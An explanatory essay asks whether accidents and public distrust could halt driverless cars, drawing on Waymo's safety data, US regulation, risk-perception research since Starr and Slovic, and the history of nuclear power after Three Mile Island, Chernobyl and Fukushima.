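# Driverless cars and public tolerance of risk: could accidents and low trust stop a safer technology?

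## Driverless cars, the authorities that permit them and the toll of human driving

A driverless car does all of its own driving on public roads, with nobody at the wheel. Most of those in the United States are robotaxis, cars for hire that a passenger calls with a phone. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest fleet. When it published *Advice, not control* (2026) in February, its 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. Companies like Waymo promise cars that crash less than people do, and Waymo's record so far is consistent with that promise. Most people still distrust the cars, and California has taken Waymo's off its freeways twice in 2026.

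### Who does the driving

Much of the confusion about driverless cars comes from software that does only part of the driving. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Tesla sells the best-known version as "Full Self-Driving", a misleading name because the driver has to supervise it the whole time. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), a letter to three US senators, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes Tesla's product as driver assistance that the company hopes will one day be capable of automated driving.

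An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without relying on a human to take over. A Waymo robotaxi has one, and its passenger can sleep in the back seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, uses the slogan "You Drive, You Monitor" for driver assistance and "System Drives, You Ride" for automated driving. Engineers use a finer scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. Full Self-Driving in a customer's car is Level 2 and a Waymo is Level 4. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, but the driver must take over when those conditions change. Level 5, a car that could drive anywhere, is still in development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger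 Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

The line is cleaner on paper than in court. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one of them. By definition the human was responsible. A jury nevertheless returned a verdict that included $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, as Smith recounts. (Tesla now runs robotaxis too, so the badge on a car no longer settles which technology was driving it.)

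An automated driving system's *operating conditions* are the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its designers intend it to drive, or in which the authorities allow it to. Waymo tested on freeways for years before offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Operating conditions also limit what a safety record can show, because a fleet that never drives on icy mountain roads has no record on them.

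Even within its operating conditions, a driverless car meets situations that its software cannot resolve with confidence. The software then sends a request to *remote assistance* staff, who give advice without steering the car, and it either uses the advice or discards it. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. A message takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. One American team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can also move a stopped car, as The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

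Outsiders do not know how much the cars depend on this help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies in 2026 and reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which goes beyond assistance in the sense used above. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous because so many people work behind the scenes.

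When cars have a safety defect, the usual remedy is a *recall*, the manufacturer's formal correction of the defect. For driverless cars, the correction is often new software sent over the air, so a company can recall its entire fleet while keeping it in service.

In the United States, the federal government and the states share control over driverless cars. NHTSA regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles on their roads. NHTSA writes safety standards, collects crash reports, investigates defects and can require a recall, but manufacturers test and certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve each model before sale. It has also not finished a rule on how well an automated driving system must drive. The states grant permission to operate, and 43 had passed laws on automated vehicles by June 2026, according to the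 Congressional Research Service. Those laws differ on what kinds of service a company may run and on whether a backup driver must sit in the car. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to limit what states may regulate, but none has become law. For now, as Smith reminded the senators, it is the states that can order an unsafe vehicle off the road.

### The toll and how to measure it

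Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011, not in the number of deaths. Crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. More than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Low- and middle-income countries account for 92% of road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), so American deaths are a small part of the total.

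That toll is still about 100 people a day. In its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), NHTSA estimated 36,640 deaths for the year, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. It expects a firmer count in early 2027. The decline has continued, with an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

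A raw count cannot compare a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis with a whole country's drivers. For that one needs a rate, which is the number of events divided by the distance driven. Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025, so the death rate was

36,640 deaths ÷ 3,324 billion miles = 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles,

or one death for every 91 million miles. In the first half of 2026 the rate was 1.02. Crash rates work the same way, with crashes of some defined severity in place of deaths. If a fleet had two injury crashes per million miles where human drivers had ten (invented numbers), its rate would be 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 of theirs, and one would say it had 80% fewer.

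It is hard to choose a human crash rate to compare with that of driverless cars. The national average mixes city streets with country roads, and state death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A robotaxi company could look good or bad simply because of where it operates. The fair comparison is therefore with a *human benchmark*, the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same miles in the same places. Researchers have to estimate this rate, and much of the argument over driverless safety is about how to do so.

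Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers cause one death every 91 million miles on average, and Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, needs about 23 weeks to drive that far. Whether the fleet has no deaths or two in that time may be luck. Injury crashes are far more common, so they allow an earlier comparison. Because the software keeps changing, part of any long record comes from versions no longer in use.

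### The argument under examination

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, complains of a double standard. People demand flawless machines and accept deaths at the hands of human drivers as the cost of daily travel, and the double standard kills by slowing the safer technology down. Carried one step further, from slowing to stopping, the argument has five premises:

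1. Human driving kills more than a million people a year.
2. Driverless cars can cut that number, because they crash less than human drivers do over the same miles.
3. People judge a machine's failure more harshly than a human driver's.
4. A few failures that the companies could have avoided might therefore bring driverless cars to a halt.
5. The halt would cost lives, because people would go on driving the miles that safer machines could have driven.

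Only the first claim is beyond dispute. The second has good support where Waymo operates (the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers), but it is a forecast for other roads and other companies.

Slotkin explains the third by arguing that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised driver. That may well be true, but there is also a sound reason to react more strongly to a robotaxi's crash than to a drunk driver's. The drunk driver's crash reveals almost nothing about other drivers, whereas a fault in a robotaxi's software may be present in every car in the fleet, and the public has no way to check.

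The fourth premise does not follow from the third, because distrust alone does not take driverless cars off the road. An official with the legal power, a legislature or the company itself has to do that. The argument therefore needs to explain how public opinion reaches these people and how they respond to it.

Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Over that distance, human drivers would kill two or three people at the national average rate. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, parking all of them for a year would therefore lead directly to only two or three more deaths. If cars with half the human death rate had driven all of America's miles in 2025, about 18,000 fewer people would have died. A halt could lead to that many deaths only if it delayed the day when driverless cars are common. A short stop to correct a real fault might even save lives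 overall, particularly if the fault would otherwise have spread as the fleet grew.

### Two kinds of human error

The avoidable failures in the fourth premise are human failures too. People write an automated driving system's software, decide when it is ready, choose its operating conditions and respond to its requests for guidance, and they make mistakes. The usual argument that driverless cars remove human error concerns drivers' mistakes on the road, such as speeding, drinking or looking at a phone. The much-quoted figure of 94% of crashes refers to these mistakes.

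Smith treats the companies as the drivers, acting partly through machines and partly through staff. On that view, it matters little whether a bad manoeuvre began with the software or with the staff. An investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that examines serious transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. The companies had all assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case it did not.

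Waymo's cars operated safely during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but the company had failed to prepare for a foreseeable problem. Traffic signals went dark across a third of the city, and the cars treated them as four-way stops, sometimes asking remote staff for confirmation first. The requests came in faster than staff could clear them, and cars stood still at the junctions. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee had warned about almost exactly this a year earlier. Slotkin, whose account is more favourable, notes that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections with no crashes or injuries.

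A driver's lapse endangers the people near that car, while a company's lapse can affect its whole fleet at once. A company can also correct its whole fleet, whereas no one can correct all tired drivers that way. This reach is one reason a company's conduct matters so much. Another is that establishing safety directly takes millions of miles, so Smith proposes the company's trustworthiness as the best substitute, and a company that hides its failures loses that trustworthiness too.

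### Three kinds of halt

Whether accidents could halt driverless cars depends heavily on what one counts as a halt.

- A *restriction* closes some roads or conditions to a fleet. California's order of November 11, 2026 is one: it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and left them running on surface streets.
- A *suspension* stops one company. Its rivals carry on, and may even pick up its passengers.
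- A *ban* stops every company in a place, whatever each one's record.

The heavy loss of life that the argument predicts would require something close to the last of these, over a wide area and for years. A restriction may lead to very few extra deaths, and Smith thinks that local limits make the worst outcome less likely. Smith compares a community's power to set its own rules to a boiler's release valve, which lets out pressure before it can cause an explosion. If Smith is right, a freeway order that looks like the first step towards a ban could help prevent one.

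Formal orders do not account for every pause in service. After California's order, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

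## 1969 to 1988: Why people accept some risks and refuse others

An official who closes a freeway to a driverless fleet has decided that some level of risk is too high. In the late 1960s Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find that level from accident statistics. Psychologists later asked people directly and got a rather different answer.

### Reading acceptance off the death toll

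Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates of long-established technologies show how much risk people will accept, and can serve as a standard for new ones. Economists call this method *revealed preference* because it uses people's behavior as evidence of what they want.

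Starr began with miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with roughly the third power of their wages. The next step was to estimate the risk of death and the money value of several other activities, and to divide them into *voluntary risks*, which people choose to take, and risks that others impose on them. The same pattern seemed to hold in both groups:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

People would therefore accept 2³ = 8 times the risk for twice the benefit. The curve for voluntary activities lay about three orders of magnitude above the curve for involuntary ones, so Starr concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk when the risk is voluntary. Starr also proposed the risk of dying from disease as a psychological yardstick for judging other risks. The death rate from car travel had fallen as car travel spread, and had settled close to the death rate from disease once nearly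 everyone travelled by car.

Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station. He took this as the level of risk society had accepted in return for electricity, and used it as a criterion for nuclear plants. Anyone who calls a robotaxi safe enough because it is safer than human drivers reasons in a similar way, treating the deaths from human driving as a level of risk society has accepted.

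Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's calculation with his own data and got very different results. A miner's wage pays mostly for ordinary work, so they subtracted about $2 an hour for that, and the third-power curve became nearly a straight line. In their best fits, accepted risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. Because the two curves cross, they are not separated by a fixed ratio of 1,000 or any other number.

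The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. The position of the natural hazards point was arbitrary because Starr had assigned them no benefit. Classifying driving as involuntary can be defended, since many Americans cannot get to work without a car, but with so few points, calling it voluntary would have changed the whole curve. The benefit estimates were also unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

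Car travel grew about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have bought cars because they could afford them, rather than because of how the risk compared with the disease yardstick.

Starr's original papers included caveats that later users tended to drop, but some of the objections would stand even with perfect data. People act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information, while the statistics count only actual deaths. Past preferences may not last. Someone who drives because there is no bus reveals very little about whether they find the death rate acceptable. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control seem to matter a great deal. This part of Starr's result has lasted better than the number.

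### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, recruited through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some people judged only the benefits and others only the risk of dying. Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the benefit or risk.

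Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. The study defined the acceptable level as the one at which more safety would not be worth its cost. The instructions described this judgement as "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and Fox-Glassman and Weber reused them when they repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

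The answers undercut Starr's starting point, because respondents did not think society had reached the balance of risk and benefit that he inferred from the statistics. They thought most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. Only the levels of risk they considered acceptable rose with benefit. A defender of Starr could correctly reply that people answering a questionnaire can ask for more safety without giving anything up. The definition of "acceptable" only partly answers this objection.

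Finally, participants rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. The first six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well those exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, whether skill or care can avert it, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread, and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

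Many of these ratings were correlated. Risks rated as voluntary, for instance, also tended to be rated as well known and controllable. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a smaller number, reduced the nine scales to two factors. The first, *dread*, combined catastrophic potential, likelihood of death and gut fear. The second, *unfamiliarity* (the researchers called it "unknown risk"), covered hazards that were new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

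Researchers originally grouped involuntary exposure with unfamiliarity, but later work linked it more closely to dread. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 paper in *Science*, Slovic counted lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits as part of dread. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 survey online in 2013, they found that dread had more influence than before, and that involuntariness and lack of control contributed more to it. In risk research, dread therefore means the degree to which people feel a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary.

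### Nuclear power and the car

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared it with X-rays, which also expose people to radiation. Respondents found X-rays more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful, so radiation alone cannot explain the fear.

The same researchers also asked students, members of a business club and professional risk experts the same questions. The experts' ratings correlated closely with annual deaths (0.92), while those of the three lay groups correlated only moderately (0.50 to 0.62). The League's respondents ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 and motor vehicles second, while the experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th.

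Part of the gap came from the disasters people imagined. When asked about an exceptionally bad year for nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents because "prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, but that exclusion hardly explains a figure of 100,000.

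All three lay groups rated cars highly risky. In the 2013 survey, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and nuclear power 64, against an average of about 30. Their benefit scores were nearly equal, at 60 and 58. People tolerate road deaths even though they consider driving risky, probably because the hazard is familiar, kills a few people at a time and leaves drivers feeling that their own skill protects them.

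These results are group averages from small samples, and they explain differences in ratings between hazards better than differences in fear between people. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed an early data set from Slovic's group and found that perceived risk rose with the number of deaths people expected, while dread did not. They also found that perceived personal benefits affected the risk ratings. If the same holds for driverless cars, a good crash record might lower the number of deaths people expect without reducing their dread.

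### How a small accident becomes a large event

A train wreck can kill many people yet affect almost nobody except the bereaved, while a small accident in a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country if people infer that nobody understands or controls the reactor. Slovic calls what people infer from an accident its *signal value*. A *signal event* is an accident whose effect on opinion and policy far exceeds its direct harm, because people read it as a warning. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation.

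Signal value makes a robotaxi's crash more alarming than a drunk driver's, but it depends on the kind of failure. People learn little about a robotaxi's software when a speeding driver hits the car from behind, but a good deal more when the car drives past a stopped school bus.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how news of an accident spreads, using a model borrowed from communications engineering. An accident gives off signals that pass through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and groups of friends. Each station drops some of the information, strengthens or weakens the rest, attaches a meaning to it and passes it on. Heavy coverage amplifies a risk even when it is accurate, and so do public disputes between experts, dramatic headlines and powerful symbols.

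People then act on what they have heard. They stop buying, complain to politicians or sue, and the effects spread beyond the original product or company. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or. Rival French makers were pleased when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of it because of bacteria, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. A robotaxi company could likewise lose passengers after a competitor's crash.

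Signals can also weaken as they spread, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. One of their examples is driving without a seat belt, a well-documented danger that aroused little public interest. A regulator's order is also a signal. Some people will take a suspension as proof that the cars are dangerous, and others as a sign that someone competent is overseeing them.

The framework that Kasperson and colleagues offered explains past events persuasively but is weak at forecasting. They acknowledged this and left it to later research to find out which accidents would be amplified. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but it is hard to say that a risk has been amplified without some level to compare it with, and in practice that level is usually the experts' estimate.

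Later experiments support part of the mechanism. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe one in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and found that the risk grew in the retelling. This supports the part about friends and neighbours, but the experiment did not test the role of agencies and newspapers.

### Mistakes or judgements?

Suppose that the public fears a technology far more than its death toll warrants. Should a regulator give in?

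In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi complained that society overreacts to improbable but vivid risks and to those of frontier technologies, and does too little about familiar dangers such as cars and diet. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, proposed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that a small body of expert civil servants, shielded from politics, should set priorities for regulating risk. The law professor Cass Sunstein has argued that strong emotion leads people to neglect probability, and that cost-benefit analysis is a useful check on this tendency. These arguments rest on the moral claim that money and attention are limited, and that allocating them according to fear leads to deaths that a calmer policy would have prevented.

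Slovic, by contrast, read the same surveys as evidence that lay people count things the annual number of deaths leaves out, such as who bears the risk, who profits and whether anyone asked them. Dan Kahan, another law professor, went further in a reply to Sunstein written with Slovic and others. They argued that people's fears partly express their ideas of a good society, so experts who "correct" the fears may be overruling values without admitting it. Attempts to explain the numbers to the public multiplied from the mid-1980s, but Slovic and Howard Kunreuther concluded in *Science, Values, & Risk* that, despite local successes, these had not stemmed the major conflicts.

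Both sides are right about something, and asking what would change a person's mind often shows which side is right in a given case. Someone who opposes robotaxis because they believe the cars kill more people per mile than human drivers do has made a factual claim that data can refute. Someone who objects to a company testing its product on streets where children walk may accept every figure and still object. A regulator need not defer to the factual error. It cannot answer the second objection with a crash rate, but it may decide, after hearing the objection, that the lives saved matter more.

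Trust is harder to classify, because it looks like a feeling but can rest on sound reasoning. If a company has concealed a failure, people have good reason to doubt its next statistic.

### The passenger and the pedestrian

The nine scales used in 1978 apply well enough to driverless cars, though nobody rated driverless cars at the time. Passengers and other road users would probably rate them differently.

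Passengers in a driverless car take the risk voluntarily and get something for it, but they have no control over it once the car moves off. Someone who switches from driving to riding may therefore face a lower risk but like it less. Later experiments tested how much safer people want the car to be. The technology is also unfamiliar, because it is new and its workings are obscure. A crash kills at most a few people, so a robotaxi should score far below a nuclear reactor on catastrophic potential, unless people picture one bad software update reaching thousands of cars at once. People may become familiar with the technology as they use it. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience of a hazard, such as driving, can reassure people.

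Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from driverless cars, get no ride in return, and can avoid it only by staying indoors. Looking both ways helps, but not if the car does something no human driver would do. All of this pushes the rating towards dread. Yet pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and cannot control whether those drivers are drunk. The main differences are that human driving is old and its dangers are well known, while a robotaxi's risk comes from a company that profits from running it. Pedestrians may also gain a great deal if the cars hit fewer people.

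A passenger who reads about a crash can stop riding in driverless cars, but a pedestrian who wants to avoid the risk has to persuade a city council, a legislature or a state agency to remove the cars.

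## 1979 to 2026: What three accidents did to nuclear power

Accidents and fear only partly explain why nuclear power stalled, although it is the standard example of a safer technology that they stopped. Reactors kill far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, and Italy and Germany closed theirs after accidents in other countries. But utilities in the United States had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first of the three accidents.

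### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, both as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and cooling water poured out, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group.

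A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they relied on the level in a neighbouring vessel. It looked high, so they assumed that water covered the core and cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated and partly melted. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have stayed minor.

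The operators made the mistake, but others had made it likely by failing to warn them clearly. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident found that engineers at the manufacturer had recognised the danger, but that no clear warning had reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

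The roughly two million people around Three Mile Island received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for reactor safety. Nobody at the site boundary could have received more than about a year's worth of natural radiation. Several independent groups looked for health effects and detected none.

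The NRC then demanded better instruments and operator training, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The nuclear companies set up an institute to police one another. No American authority banned nuclear power, but the undamaged Unit 1, which was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, did not run again until October 1985. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the country's last reactor.

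### Chernobyl, 1986

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test at low power with some protective systems switched off. In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. Power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. Because the reactor had no containment structure, the burning core released radioactive material into the air for more than a week.

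In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) blame the Chernobyl accident on operator negligence and critical design flaws. One flaw was in the control rods, which are supposed to stop the reaction but could briefly accelerate it. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another reactor in 1983 but had not properly warned the operators. After the accident, the government told local residents nothing for 36 hours. It admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, and children in the region went on drinking contaminated milk.

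Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll range from under a hundred to 60,000. It is undisputed that two workers died in the explosion and 28 people died of radiation sickness soon afterwards. By 2015 doctors in the affected regions had also diagnosed 19,233 thyroid cancers in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and a United Nations committee attributed about a quarter of them to radiation. Most patients survive thyroid cancer. Using normal survival rates, Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* estimates that the cancers attributed to radiation caused between 96 and 385 deaths.

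The much higher totals come from the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that every unit of radiation adds the same cancer risk, however small the dose. Multiplying a tiny risk by hundreds of millions of Europeans gives thousands of deaths. WHO (2011) cites one such projection of 16,000 deaths in Europe by 2065. Our World in Data doubts that very low doses do this much harm and estimates 300 to 500 deaths in all.

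Cancer statistics cannot show which of these figures is right. In *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing on their 2006 study, Cardis, Krewski and colleagues reported no rise in European cancer rates that they could clearly attribute to Chernobyl, apart from thyroid cancer in the worst-hit regions. But the projected 16,000 deaths over almost 80 years would average about 200 a year, and cancer kills more than a million Europeans a year, so the rise would not be visible even if the projection were correct.

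Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power in November 1987. The questions were fairly technical. One concerned the state's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, and none asked whether to close the existing plants. Large majorities voted against the industry on all three. Governments read the result as a rejection of nuclear power altogether, and the last Italian reactors closed in 1990.

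### Fukushima, 2011

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators. The cooling failed and three reactors melted down. Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but management asked for further study instead of building higher defences. A commission of Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulator.

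People in the nuclear industry had therefore seen a warning before each of the three accidents. The failures were avoidable in the same sense as the driverless-car failures that worry the technology's supporters.

Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima and 2,313 to the evacuation. More than 160,000 people left the area, including patients from hospitals and care homes, and many spent months in crowded gyms. The second figure is rather uncertain because the earthquake and tsunami had also wrecked the region, and nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed. Still, the response to the accident very probably killed more people than the radiation did.

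Silvio Berlusconi's government had been planning to bring nuclear power back to Italy. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of those who voted in a second referendum rejected the plan.

A German government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, nine years before Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, then reversed itself within days of the accident and closed eight of the seventeen reactors for good that year. The rest were to close by the end of 2022, but the last three ran until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce. Fukushima therefore brought forward many closures that were already planned.

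### What the retreat cost

To compare energy sources fairly, one divides the deaths each causes by the electricity it produces. The unit is the terawatt-hour, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* counts deaths from accidents and air pollution together:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
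| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | about 18 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, over all the nuclear electricity generated from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 terawatt-hours = 0.03.

With the highest estimate for Chernobyl, 60,000, the result would be 0.64, still 38 times lower than coal's. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls and is probably too low for the world as a whole. The ranking of coal and nuclear power therefore doesn't depend on which estimate for Chernobyl is right.

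The effect of closing a reactor depends on what replaces its electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated this effect for the German closures that followed Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared a case with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running.

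Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for the extra wind and solar power that Germany built. This cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. A 2019 draft of the study gave a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, with some 1,100 extra deaths a year, so its death estimate may also be too high. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate analysis of hourly data, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, or about 480 a year over the twelve years from the first closures to the last.

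The phase-out also had a benefit, since a closed reactor is much less likely to have an accident. The phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one accident costing €300 billion to €800 billion every century. Makarin and colleagues report an estimate of $68 billion for the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl. That estimate excludes lost land and much else, but the world has had only two accidents of that class, and Germany had only seventeen reactors. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the phase-out would look worthwhile only to policymakers who significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

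Even so, 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people can picture a reactor accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The German movement against nuclear power was also decades old by then, and people who worried about nuclear waste had a reason to support the policy, one that the air-pollution figures don't cover.

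Far more people would die if a country gave up nuclear power entirely and burned coal instead. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional early deaths a year.

### Orders that collapsed before the accident

The accidents are responsible for all of this only if they caused the retreat from nuclear power. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…*, argue that accidents mostly did not cause the retreat in the United States. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979.

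The simplest reason was that the country no longer needed so many power stations. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks, demand grew by only about 3% a year. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than their customers ever use at once. The surplus reached 35% in 1975 and stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984.

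Borrowing was also getting more expensive, with interest rates peaking at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. A reactor takes years to build and earns nothing until it runs, so high rates raise its cost more than a gas plant's. Companies had added to their problems by starting construction with as little as 10% of the design finished. A 1978 law let independent producers compete with the utilities, which made it harder for utilities to charge customers for a reactor that ran over budget.

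Koomey and Hultman allow that the accident may have had some effect. The quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. Construction times rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. These later plants were probably half-built when the NRC brought in its new rules, so their owners had to alter work already done. Koomey and Hultman call this pattern suggestive, but falling demand gave utilities another reason to slow down. Costs also escalated in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident like Three Mile Island.

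Some of the added expense was needed to make reactors safe and was not an overreaction. For example, operators who can't see the water level over the core need a better instrument.

The industry's loss of credibility doesn't fully belong on their list of rival causes, because Three Mile Island caused much of it, after the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. Even so, the record of reactor orders is strong evidence for the other causes. The accident probably had much more effect on how many half-built reactors utilities finished, and what those cost, than on how many new ones they ordered.

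The evidence on Chernobyl at first seems to point the other way. Makarin and colleagues compared countries over time and found an immediate, lasting fall in the growth of nuclear power after 1986, mainly in democracies. They estimate that this fall led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States, but warn readers not to take the worldwide figure literally. The American figure is especially hard to accept because the reactors that opened there in the 1980s had been ordered in 1973 or earlier, so openings would soon have dried up even without Chernobyl.

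Their evidence on politics is more convincing, and it suggests that nuclear power's competitors took advantage of public fear to influence the politicians who could stop the technology. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies gave more to candidates for the US Congress, and members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been the case before the accident. Newspapers that relied on fossil-fuel advertising began to print more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it, though they took no greater interest in other questions of public safety. Donors may partly have rewarded politicians who had already changed their minds, but the British case is difficult to explain that way.

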